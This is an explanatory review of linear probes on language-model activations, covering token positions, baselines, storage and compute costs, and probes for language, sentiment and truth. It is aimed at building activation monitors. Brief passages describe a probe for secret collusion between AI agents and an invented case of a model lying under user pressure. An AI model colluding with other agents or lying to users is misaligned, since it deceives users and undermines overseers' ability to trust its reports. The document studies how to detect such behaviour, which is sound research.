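Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested a way to find good positions to probe without labels. They had two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, guide an agent through small grid mazes. Their probes used one activation from the model's written reasoning to predict which of four moves the model would make if its reasoning stopped there. To select positions, they converted each activation into probabilities over the model's vocabulary and measured how much probability went to direction words, a quantity they call loudness.

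The table gives the balanced accuracy of the linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing gives 0.25.

| Probe trained on | Tested on loud positions | Tested on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Loud positions | 0.800 | 0.609 |
| Random positions | 0.751 | 0.655 |

Both probes did better on loud positions, so the advantage doesn't come only from better training data. The advantage was also larger than the effect of the layer, since loud positions beat random ones by 0.12–0.16 at every layer of this model, while accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Dimofte and colleagues kept 20 positions per chain of reasoning, but the probe read each one as a separate example with its own label, so this is a result for k = 1, not k = 20.

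The same table shows why the probe needs retraining at each k. On either kind of position, the probe trained on the other kind scored about 0.05 lower than the one trained on the same kind. Changing the number of tokens can have a similar effect, because an average of 50 activations varies less than a single activation and has a different typical value. For example, probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

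For a monitor that runs one fixed probe throughout a conversation, the useful curve is the fixed probe's accuracy. Plotting it beside the curve for probes retrained at every token shows how much accuracy is lost by not retraining, provided both curves use the same test texts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests some of its fixed and retrained probes on different examples, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to that loss.

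Finally, the curve needs confidence intervals. A good method is the paired bootstrap, which draws a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats, and recalculates the difference in accuracy between the k-token probe and the full-text probe. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Related texts, such as answers to the same question, should be drawn as a group. TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question, and Sadeghi and Becker note that intervals are too narrow if they treat those answers as independent.

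### What counts as enough

Let A(k) be the accuracy of the probe that reads k tokens and A(full) that of the full-text probe. For a stated margin m, the number of tokens that is enough is the smallest k for which

A(full) − A(k) ≤ m

On a small test set, this condition can hold by chance. A stricter version requires the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference to be at most m.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the test set has 1,000 film reviews, the full-text probe labels 91.6% of them correctly, and the margin is 2 percentage points.

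| Tokens read | Accuracy | Points below the full-text probe | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 7.6 | 5.3 to 9.9 |
| 2 | 86.1% | 5.5 | 3.4 to 7.6 |
| 4 | 88.4% | 3.2 | 1.5 to 4.9 |
| 8 | 90.2% | 1.4 | −0.1 to 2.9 |
| 16 | 91.0% | 0.6 | −0.6 to 1.8 |
| 32 | 91.3% | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |

Eight tokens are enough by the simple definition, and sixteen by the strict one. With 10,000 reviews and the same accuracies, the interval for eight tokens would shrink to about 0.9 to 1.9, and eight would be enough by both definitions. With a margin of 5 points, four tokens would be enough, while with a margin of 1 point and 1,000 reviews, even 32 would not be enough by the strict definition. A claim that eight tokens are enough is therefore hard to interpret without the margin and the size of the test set.

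The definition also depends on a good full-text probe. If that probe uses a poor pooling rule, k = 1 may count as enough even though a better rule could gain several points of accuracy from the remaining tokens.

### Text length

If harmful requests in a dataset are longer than harmless ones, a probe can score well by detecting length. The simplest control is to match the lengths of the two groups. Another is to measure how well length alone predicts the label. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens, and with random directions.

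Researchers can also remove length from the activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) did this for probes that predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct will solve a programming task. The probe read only the last token of the prompt. The model solved 178 of the 444 tasks at the first attempt. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, but prompt length alone reached 0.657, perhaps because harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions.

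An activation in this model has 2,560 numbers. For each number h_j, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to its relationship with prompt length L on the training tasks, and subtracted the line's prediction:

h_j′ = h_j − (α_j + β_j L)

A new probe trained on the adjusted activations had an AUROC of 0.842, so most of the signal remained. Subtracting a straight line leaves any curved relationship with prompt length in place, but that seems a minor problem here, because three nonlinear models given only the prompt length scored 0.642–0.657, no better than the simple one.

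This rules out length as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that the model predicts its own mistakes. The tasks range from easy to hard, so a probe that detects difficulty would also predict failure. The reported uncertainty of ±0.008 describes the average over 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for an AUROC of 0.88 with 178 successes and 266 failures gives about ±0.035, which is a better guide to how the result might change on new tasks.

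### Topic

When related texts appear in both the training and the test set, a probe can do well by recognising the topic. It may learn, for instance, that one question mostly has false answers in the dataset. Putting all texts about the same question, scenario or topic in the same set controls for this.

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports results under both kinds of split for ACT-ViT, a false-answer detector that reads many activations and is more complex than a linear probe. With activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.876 when the researchers split the data by answer and 0.854 when they split it by question. On TyDiQA-GP, another question-answering dataset, the scores were 0.868 and 0.828, respectively.

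Sometimes little signal remains after such a control. In *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal*, the AUROC of a probe for secret collusion between AI agents fell to about 0.55–0.60, and the researchers found no layer whose signal held reliably across scenarios. They suspect that ordinary cross-validation overstates reliability when related scenarios appear on both sides of the train-test split.

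### Words that give the label away

If every negative review contains "refund", a search for that word will do as well as any probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well such clues predict the labels in several well-known probing studies by training classifiers on short runs of letters and words from the text, without using a model's activations.

In the tests of truth probes, the text classifier's accuracy was near chance on most sets of true and false statements, but 0.97–0.99 on two sets that compare the sizes of numbers. Training and testing a probe on either of those two sets therefore gives little evidence that it reads more than the wording. Testing on a new topic was much more informative. After training on the number comparisons, the text classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97.

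Probes for a user's age, gender, education and economic status in Llama-2-Chat had accuracies of 0.94–0.98, while a text classifier reached 0.92–0.98. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes, so a probe could add little to what the classifier detected from the text.

Garg suggests reporting a probe's score as a share of the available room:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

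The floor is the text classifier's score, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. For the translations, with a ceiling of 1, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. The floor also matters when choosing the margin for "enough". If a text classifier got 88% of the invented film reviews right, the full-text probe would add only 3.6 points, and a margin of 2 points would give up more than half of that gain.

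The text classifier should receive all the text the model has processed, even if the probe reads only one token, because attention can carry information from earlier words into that token's activation. For a probe on an unfinished answer, this means the text up to the same point. A check that takes less compute is to probe the embedding layer, which comes before any attention. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, a probe on this layer could tell correct from incorrect continuations because they differed in many tokens. When that is possible, a perfect score at a later layer is not evidence that the model has computed which continuation is correct.

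### Untrained models

Even in an untrained network with random weights, the activations depend on the words in the text. A probe can use this information, so its score on an untrained copy of the model is another useful baseline.

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained a small model with 35 million parameters on simple computer-written stories. Their probes combined the activations of all tokens to predict a story's topic, theme, style and narrative features. The probes reached about 40% of the best probe's accuracy on a copy of the model with entirely random weights, and 50–80% of it when only the attention was disabled.

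The trained model clearly adds something, but the attention result is a reason for caution about probes that read many tokens. Without attention, each activation holds information about its own token only, so a probe that reads many tokens can use only a kind of word count, while a one-token probe has just one word. The accuracy a probe reaches on an untrained model will therefore probably rise with k, the number of tokens read. Checking this baseline only at k = 1 would make the gains from reading more tokens look larger than they are.

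### Labelled examples are a separate budget

A token curve plots accuracy against the number of tokens used from each text, with the number of labelled texts held fixed. Extra tokens from a text share its label, topic and writer, so they can't add the variety that more labelled texts would.

The number of tokens a probe reads can still affect how many labelled texts it needs. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a probe that reads the average of k activations has 4,096 weights for any k, while a probe that reads 16 activations joined end to end has 65,536. With few labelled texts, the larger probe may overfit, and accuracy would then fall as k increases even if the extra tokens were informative.

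Tyagi and Heimersheim also trained the same probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples to measure how much their large surplus of negatives helped. They did this for spam on Gemma-2-9B and for dishonesty on Llama-3.3-70B, where the unbalanced set had 340 negatives. With 1–10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probe designs by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50–150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

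For a monitor, the share of spam caught at a low false-alarm rate matters as well as AUROC. At a threshold that flags 1% of normal emails, the extra negatives raised that share by 0.093 when positives were scarce. When the same probes were tested on text messages, the extra negatives lowered the share caught at that false-alarm rate by 0.031, although they raised AUROC by 0.012. Extra negatives seem to help mainly on data similar to the training set.

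Doubling the number of positives with new spam written by GPT-4o-mini raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold in this way made performance worse, perhaps because the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Larger Qwen3 models needed fewer positives, though the trend was not perfectly steady.

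Tyagi and Heimersheim compared a few pooling rules but did not vary k. A complete study would vary both k and the number of labelled examples, and report accuracy for each combination.

### What each token costs

In Llama-3.1-8B, one token's activation at one layer consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, it takes up 8,192 bytes, about 8 KB. The table shows the storage needed for texts of 300 tokens.

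| What is stored for each text | One text | One million texts |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| Average of all tokens, one layer | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| All 300 tokens, one layer | 2.5 MB | 2.5 TB |
| All 300 tokens, all 32 layers | 79 MB | 79 TB |

Reading fewer tokens can thus cut storage 300-fold, but so can averaging the activations before saving them. Only methods that use the tokens separately, such as attention probes or the maximum score, require storing them all during training. The extra storage doesn't always improve accuracy much. When ACT-ViT went from 20 token slots to 100 on TruthfulQA, activation storage rose about fivefold and AUROC went from 0.854 to 0.857, well within the variation between runs. The answers were short, though, so most of the added slots probably held nothing new.

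The probe needs very little computation, however many tokens it reads. Scoring one token takes 4,096 multiplications, and scoring all 300 takes about 1.2 million. The model itself needs roughly eight billion multiplications per token, about one for each of its weights, or 2.4 trillion for the text. Scoring one token instead of 300 therefore reduces the total computation by only about one part in two million. Reusing the model's activations instead of running a second language model as a monitor saves much more computation. McKenzie and colleagues put that saving at six orders of magnitude.

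Choosing which tokens to score can take far more computation than scoring them. To measure loudness, a monitor has to compare an activation with the model's whole vocabulary. With 128,000 entries, that takes about half a billion multiplications per token, and the monitor has to do it for every token to find the loud ones. Scoring every token with a probe would take less than 1/100,000 as many multiplications.

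Reading fewer tokens reduces waiting time only if they are the first tokens of the reply. A probe can't read the last token until the model has finished writing. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes six seconds, while a probe on the first 20 tokens can classify the reply after 0.4 seconds. If the monitor stops the reply at that point, not generating the other 280 tokens also saves over two trillion multiplications.

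## Language and sentiment

Of the four properties, language and sentiment seem likely to need the fewest tokens. Most words belong to only one language or a few, so almost any part of a text shows its language. Sentiment may depend on two or three words in a paragraph, and a "not" in front of one of them can reverse it. One activation can be enough for either property, but for sentiment it has to come from the right position in the text.

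### Language from the final token

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese at every layer of six open models. They used 5,000 training and 2,500 validation sentences per language from XNLI, a collection of translated sentences. Each probe read only the activation at the final token, after the model had processed the whole sentence. For comparison, they also trained nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer.

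They report an accuracy above 90%, compared with 20% for guessing, at every layer after the embedding, which comes before any attention. Linear and nonlinear probes differ by less than one percentage point. The table gives their results for each model, averaged over the five languages.

| Model | Embedding | After layer 1 | Linear, average over layers | Nonlinear, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
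| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 99.8% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 98.6% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8% | 95.0% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9% | 93.4% | 85.5% | 89.9% |

Both claims fit five of the models reasonably well, but not GPT-OSS-20B. The averages may include the embedding, which would lower them by two or three points, but GPT-OSS-20B's linear probes would fall short of 90% even without it. Its nonlinear probes did 4.5 points better than its linear ones, while in the other models the two kinds differed by at most half a point.

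The probes were least accurate on Chinese, with 59.2% at the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B and 65.0% after the first layer of OpenR1-7B. This is odd, because Chinese is the only one of the five languages with its own script. The probes went through the training data at most three times, so the low accuracy may be partly due to too little training.

Kim and Lee say only that the probes read the final token. Judging by the chance-level results at the embedding, this was probably the same token in every sentence, such as an end marker or padding, at least in the Llama-based models. Accuracy at the embedding was exactly 20% for each language in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0%, 20% or 40% in OpenMath2-8B, a Llama model with extra training in mathematics. Five training runs would produce these figures if each probe gave every sentence the same label, which is all it can do when its inputs are identical. If the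 final token had been a full stop, the probes should have recognised Chinese, which has its own full stop.

If this is right, the token contained no information about the language, and attention in the first layer brought it in from the rest of the sentence. One token is then enough to identify the language, even if the token belongs to no language, as long as the model has seen a sentence before it. The experiment doesn't show that a probe could identify the language from the first word of a text.

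Kim and Lee also compared the probes' directions with the model's vocabulary. They assigned each vocabulary entry to the language whose direction it matched best, then checked whether the entry's text was in that language. This was true of only about 1% of the entries assigned to Spanish, French and German. They conclude that the probes pick up an abstract representation of language rather than surface features of words. However, their check relied on accented characters for these three languages, so a French word without accents, such as "maison", wouldn't count as French. The low figures are therefore weak evidence about what the probes detect.

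### Names, numbers and related languages

Some tokens, such as emoticons and web addresses, don't reveal a language. *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) uses a benchmark of mixed-language text in which they have the label "Other". Names and numbers don't reveal a language either. If a text begins with "Paris 2026", no probe on those two words can tell whether it will continue in English or in French. But in the middle of a French sentence, the activation at "Paris" can reflect the French words before it, so these tokens are mainly a problem near the beginning of a text.

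As a rough calculation, suppose that 30% of tokens fit more than one of the candidate languages, independently of one another. The language would then be ambiguous to a probe in 30% of texts after one token and in 2.7% after three. If two closely related languages share 80% of their tokens, it takes sixteen tokens to reach about the same low rate. Real texts will often need more, because names and numbers, which fit many languages, tend to occur together. Some sentences are ambiguous even when read in full, such as *Jeg bor i Oslo* ("I live in Oslo"), which is correct in both Danish and Norwegian.

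Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested many more languages on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They averaged activations over all of a text's tokens, so the classifier used the whole text. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a language's texts that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that language. FLORES-200 covers roughly 200 languages, NTREX-128 roughly 128, and NusaX a small group of mostly related Indonesian languages.

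| Method | Layer | FLORES-200 | NTREX-128 | NusaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | First | 94.2 | 91.4 | 95.6 |
| Linear probe | Middle | 91.8 | 90.0 | 87.1 |
| Linear probe | Last | 92.5 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | First | 83.7 | 86.1 | 65.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | Middle | 55.3 | 54.7 | 25.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | Last | 71.7 | 81.9 | 29.4 |

A linear probe can distinguish around 200 languages quite well, even in a model with half a billion parameters. The related languages were the easiest set at the first layer and the hardest at the middle layer, where the probe's score fell by more than eight points. Translations of the same sentence also had the most similar activations at the middle layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means the same direction).

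In the middle layer, the texts whose activations are most similar to a given text's often have a similar meaning but are in another language. This probably explains the poor results of the nearest-neighbour method, which assigns a text the language of its nearest neighbours. The linear probe can rely on only the directions that separate languages, regardless of meaning. An early layer is therefore a better choice than a middle one for identifying language, especially if the candidate languages are closely related.

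### Mixed-language text

A message that switches between languages needs a label, and therefore a score, for each token. A single label for the whole message would be wrong however many tokens the probe read. *MixLID* (2026) presents a dedicated classifier that labels each token, covering 111 combinations of language and script. Its training texts include passages in different languages joined together and sentences in which loanwords replace English words. It outperformed the existing tools on every language pair in the comparison.

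High overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one language. *EnTaCs* (2026) describes a similar classifier for messages that mix English with Tamil written in Latin letters. The classifier labelled 93.3% of tokens correctly, but its F1 score for Tamil tokens was 0.638. Adding messages in Tamil script to the training data made the results worse, probably because the classifier came to rely on the script. A probe trained on languages with different scripts may likewise fail when they are written in the same script.

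Both systems are trained classifiers, not linear probes on a causal model. A probe would face another difficulty where the language changes. If the first word after the switch exists in both languages, the words before it suggest the wrong one, and the model hasn't yet processed the words after it.

An activation can also reveal languages other than that of the text. Researchers have debated whether multilingual models work internally in English, and Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared methods for testing this. On ordinary prompts, they combined five neighbouring positions, starting at the middle of the prompt. One method compared activations with typical activations for each language and mostly indicated the languages of the task. Another turned the same activations directly into words and showed much more English, most clearly in models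 of middling multilingual ability such as Llama-3.1. So a probe that correctly labels a text as French doesn't show that the model "thinks" in French.

### How models gather sentiment at punctuation

Most individual tokens carry little information about sentiment. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) used a few dozen positive and negative adjectives to look for a sentiment direction in several models. They then scored ordinary web text along this direction in GPT-2, an older small model from OpenAI. For the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at either end, the scores matched GPT-4's sentiment labels about 90% of the time. The wide middle of the range was mostly neutral words.

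A model can make up for this by copying sentiment to neutral tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that models collect it at commas, full stops and certain nouns, and later read it from those tokens. They gave GPT-2 short film reviews that ended with "Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, carried sentiment from the review's adjective and verb to the word "movie" in that ending. Other heads then carried it to the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

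To test whether the model relies on these stored summaries, they removed sentiment from the activations of Pythia-2.8b, an open model from EleutherAI. The inputs were one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, each followed by "Review Sentiment:". They kept only reviews that had at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. At every layer, they replaced each activation's component along the sentiment direction with its average over the dataset.

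| What they replaced with an average | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% |
| Entire activation at commas only | 81% |
| A random direction at every token | above 99% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the first change removed most of the model's ability. Changing only the commas caused a loss of 18 points, nearly half of the first change's 38. Replacing the entire activation at the commas did little more damage than replacing only the sentiment direction, which suggests that the commas contributed almost nothing but sentiment to this task.

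The summaries mattered more when more text followed them. In another test, the model was given a text saying that Jack loves parties and then had to continue "Jack feels very". Tigges and colleagues swapped in activations from a version in which Jack hates parties, either at the phrase about parties or at the full stop after it. Swapping at the full stop had 0.29 times as much effect on the answer as swapping at the phrase when "Jack feels very" came right after, and 1.15 times as much when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

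A similar swap at commas and full stops worked in other model families. Its effect was about the same as that of the swap at the phrases in two Qwen models, about six times as large in Mistral-7B, and about 0.6 times as large in Gemma-2B.

These experiments show which activations the model uses, but they don't measure how accurate a probe would be at a comma. They do suggest that a probe is worth trying at the comma or full stop after an opinion, as well as at the adjective.

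Later work supports the general idea but not a universal rule. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that punctuation, articles and other minor words carry a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. Deleting them from prompts lowered performance on exam questions and a test of long-text understanding, even when the deleted tokens seemed irrelevant.

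Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found much more mixed results on logic questions. They fine-tuned three models on short sets of facts and rules, each followed by a question. They then set activations to zero, either at the full stops and question mark or everywhere else. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, but in only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in no layer of a Gemma model. Even the GPT-2 result may overstate the role of punctuation in general. In the later layers, the effect came mainly from the question mark, which ends the prompt, so the model has to answer from that position anyway.

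The two studies' Gemma results don't necessarily conflict, because one study is about sentiment and the other about logic, and setting most of a prompt's activations to zero is a far more drastic change than removing one direction. Still, anyone planning to read only punctuation should first test this approach on their model and property.

### A negated review, token by token

The review *I was never bored, and nothing felt cheap.* is positive, although "bored" and "cheap" are both negative words. The table shows how a sentiment probe might score the review's ten tokens at an early layer and a later one. The scores are invented, but the pattern is based on experiments on negation.

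| Position | Token | Early layer | Later layer | What has changed by the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 2 | was | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 3 | never | −1 | 0 | it reverses something, but the model hasn't seen what |
| 4 | bored | −2 | +2 | attention has brought in "never" |
| 5 | , | 0 | +1 | attention has brought in "never bored" |
| 6 | and | 0 | 0 | little |
| 7 | nothing | −1 | 0 | again, the negated word is still to come |
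| 8 | felt | 0 | 0 | little |
| 9 | cheap | −2 | +2 | attention has brought in "nothing" |
| 10 | . | 0 | +2 | attention has brought in both halves |

The important change happens at "bored", where the activation reflects mostly the word itself in early layers and the word in context in later ones. Tigges and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 with 27 short texts of the same kind. The sentiment score at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96–100% of the texts, depending on the method used to find the sentiment direction.

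*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Middle layers then build a representation of the whole phrase, closer to "mammal" than to "amphibian", and move it to the last token. They also weaken the original concept, but this contributes less. The prompts aren't about sentiment, though the same steps would explain the change at "bored".

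Context takes several layers to have its full effect. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, swapped activations between texts at each of the model's twelve layers. Layers 0–3 mainly registered whether individual words were positive or negative. Negation and sarcasm took effect mostly in layers 8–11, later than Hatua had expected. An early-layer probe could therefore get our review wrong however many tokens it uses. In our invented scores, the average over all ten tokens is −0.6 at the early layer and +0.7 at the later one. The full stop alone scores 0 at the early layer and +2 at the later one.

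Word order matters too. If the review were *Good? Not at all.*, the reversal could appear only in the activations at tokens after "Good", whatever the layer. This is a reason to read the end of a review even if the probe handles negation well.

A model can process negation internally and still answer incorrectly. In six models, Zhou and colleagues found that adding "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction in 95–98% of cases. But on the negated prompts, the models preferred the right answer only 45–58% of the time, partly because attention in later layers promoted the answer to the version without "not". Switching off that attention raised the figure to 64–69%. Comparing a middle layer with the last one may therefore be worthwhile for reviews with a lot of negation.

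### What a sentiment probe detects

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a sentiment probe's score back to the parts of the model that produced it. They trained difference-of-means probes on the last token of film-review sentences of up to 60 tokens. With a correction for the spread within each class, the probes were 80.1% accurate on new sentences in Gemma-2-2B and 63.0% accurate in Llama-3.2-1B.

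These figures understate what a probe can read from one token, because the models are small and Palit and colleagues chose the layer where the scores of positive reviews rose most steeply, which wasn't necessarily the most accurate one. Even so, 63% is low for two labels. With a similar layer choice, a probe for toxic language reached 90.9% in the same Llama model. Toxicity often shows in individual words, so the gap fits the idea that small models are poor at combining words into an overall judgement.

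To see what the probe responded to in Gemma-2-2B, researchers split the model's computation into thousands of features and traced which ones contributed to the score. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 reviews but was about equally strong in positive and negative ones, so it seems to indicate that a text is a review, not whether the review is favourable. Another feature responded to superlatives, including those in proper names. A third responded to words for surprise, regret and suspicion, and was more common in negative reviews.

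None of these features amounts to "positive" or "negative", and together they explained only part of the score. Palit and colleagues suspect that the rest depends on how the whole sentence fits together, including metaphor and negation. A probe that relies partly on superlatives and on signs that a text is a review may do worse on tweets or support emails, where these clues differ, and giving it more tokens from the same text wouldn't fix that.

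The researchers also removed features from the model's activations. When they removed those that contributed only to the probe's score, the average score fell from 28.3 to −12.1, but the model's next word never changed. When they removed those that contributed only to the next word, the word changed every time and the score stayed at about 28. At the last token, the sentiment a probe can read is largely separate from what the model is about to write. That may be why a probe can read sentiment there even when the next word has nothing to do with it.

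### After the review ends

Sentiment becomes harder to read as the model writes, as the earlier comparison of token positions showed. That comparison comes from *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, which is mainly about whether rounding errors affect probes. The experiment used 10,662 film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, 1,066 of them for testing. The models received only the review, without a question or chat formatting, and continued it by 20 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at the end of the review and at three of the generated tokens.

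| Model | End of review | 5th generated token | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.2% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 77.4% |

In Llama, the error rate almost doubled, from 12.6% to 24.6%. Each position had its own probe, so the drop in accuracy didn't come from using a probe at a position it wasn't trained on. Nonlinear probes did no better. In Llama, the accuracy of a network with three hidden layers fell from 86.7% to 73.7%.

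The figures are averages over four layers, one of them very early. At the end of the review, the early layer reached about 75% across all models and probe types, and each of the other three reached about 90%. A probe on one token should therefore reach about 90% on these sentences at a suitable layer. That agrees with the strong last-token results of Sadeghi and Becker, who found no significant gain from averaging over tokens.

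The decline most likely occurs because activations at later tokens mainly carry information relevant to the text the model is writing at that point. A continuation may move on to the plot or to a different film, which makes the original verdict less relevant. The activations at the review's own tokens still contain the verdict, and the model can retrieve it through attention if it becomes relevant again. A question such as "Was this review positive?" might therefore make sentiment readable again at a later token.

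Accuracy fell less for spam detection in the same experiment. In Llama, it dropped from 98.1% to 91.1% by the twentieth token with linear probes, but only from 99.1% to 96.5% with the three-layer network. The activations still contained much of the information about spam, though linear probes could no longer use some of it, whereas neither kind of probe could recover the missing information about sentiment.

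A monitor that needs the sentiment of a user's message should therefore compute the score at the end of that message and save it.

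## Truthfulness of statements and answers

"The city of Chicago is in" is neither true nor false until the next word completes the statement, so a probe can read the truth of a short statement like this only at that word or later. In a film review, by contrast, many words can indicate the reviewer's opinion.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) build a probe that accounts for which tokens can carry a signal about truth. They split "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into "The city of Riga is in", which can't carry such a signal, and "Latvia", which can. A probe run at "city" still produces a score. In one of their examples, probes trained on last tokens made confident predictions at "the", "city" and "of", before there was anything to judge as true or false.

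The toy model of averaging shows how this affects the token budget. "The city of Chicago is in Canada." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. Suppose only "Canada" and the full stop carry signal, with μ/σ = 1.5 and independent errors. Accuracy is 93% from reading one of them, 98% from averaging the two, and 86% from averaging all eight. In practice, averaging every token can reduce accuracy much less, as it did for Sadeghi and Becker's probes on TruthfulQA.

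### Three labels that papers mix

A "truth probe" may have been trained to predict whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether the model is lying. These invented cases show how the three labels can differ.

| Case | Is the statement true? | Is the answer correct? | Is the model lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher gives the model the text "The city of Chicago is in Canada." | No | There is no answer | No, the model didn't write it |
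| The model gives Sydney as Australia's capital, however the question is worded | No | No | No, it is mistaken |
| The model gives Sydney under pressure from a user, but Canberra when asked neutrally | No | No | Yes |
| Asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" | One word is not a statement | Yes | No |

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, study only the first label and explicitly exclude the other two. They also exclude compliance, meaning whether the model did what the user asked. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model writes "Paris is in Egypt", the statement is false, but the model has complied. Papers on "hallucination", the usual term for made-up or unsupported answers, mostly use the second label.

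The labels for false statements, wrong answers and lies overlap, because lies are usually false and wrong answers usually contain a false statement. A probe trained on one label may therefore do fairly well on another. But the labels depend on different parts of the text. A statement about Chicago can be judged on its own, whereas the correctness of the answer "Paris" depends on the question. The crucial evidence that a reply is a lie may be an instruction that came long before it, which is one reason to treat deception probes separately.

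### The end of a statement

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations a model uses to classify a statement as true or false. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model from Meta, a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Changing "Chicago" to "Toronto" makes the statement true. They ran the model on the true version and saved its activations, then ran it on the false version with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. They did this for each position and layer, and recorded how far the replacement shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

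Swapping activations had a large effect in three places. The first was the city name, where the activation probably just represents Chicago or Toronto. The second was the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write its verdict. The third was the statement's last word and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark inferred that these two tokens store whether the statement is true, much as punctuation can store sentiment. This pattern depended more on context in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

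They then trained linear probes on the activation at the full stop, without the labelled examples in front. The full stop has a practical advantage over the last word, where the main differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

Probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, in both the 13B and the 70B model and with all three training methods. Garg's text classifier failed at this kind of transfer to a new topic, so wording alone can't explain the result.

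Truth probes must use something more than the likelihood of the text, because Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and likelihood differ. For plain statements about Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that the 70B model gives it is 0.95. With "not" in the statement, the correlation is −0.89, because "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

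To test whether the model uses the probes' directions, the researchers added each direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judges a false statement true as confidently as it does a real true statement, or the reverse. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means probe trained on cities and negated cities scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52. The two probes classified statements about equally well, so either would work for monitoring, but the difference-of-means probe was much better for changing the model's behaviour.

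All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". They also don't explain why a model trained to predict text would mark statements as true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that it does so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Tracking whether the text so far is true therefore helps the model predict the next statement. They trained a one-layer model on data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and much later learned to separate true from false along a line. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models supported the idea. If the idea is right, the truth signal is still useful for prediction after the statement ends, which may be why the full stop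 is a good place to find it.

### The exact answer in a longer reply

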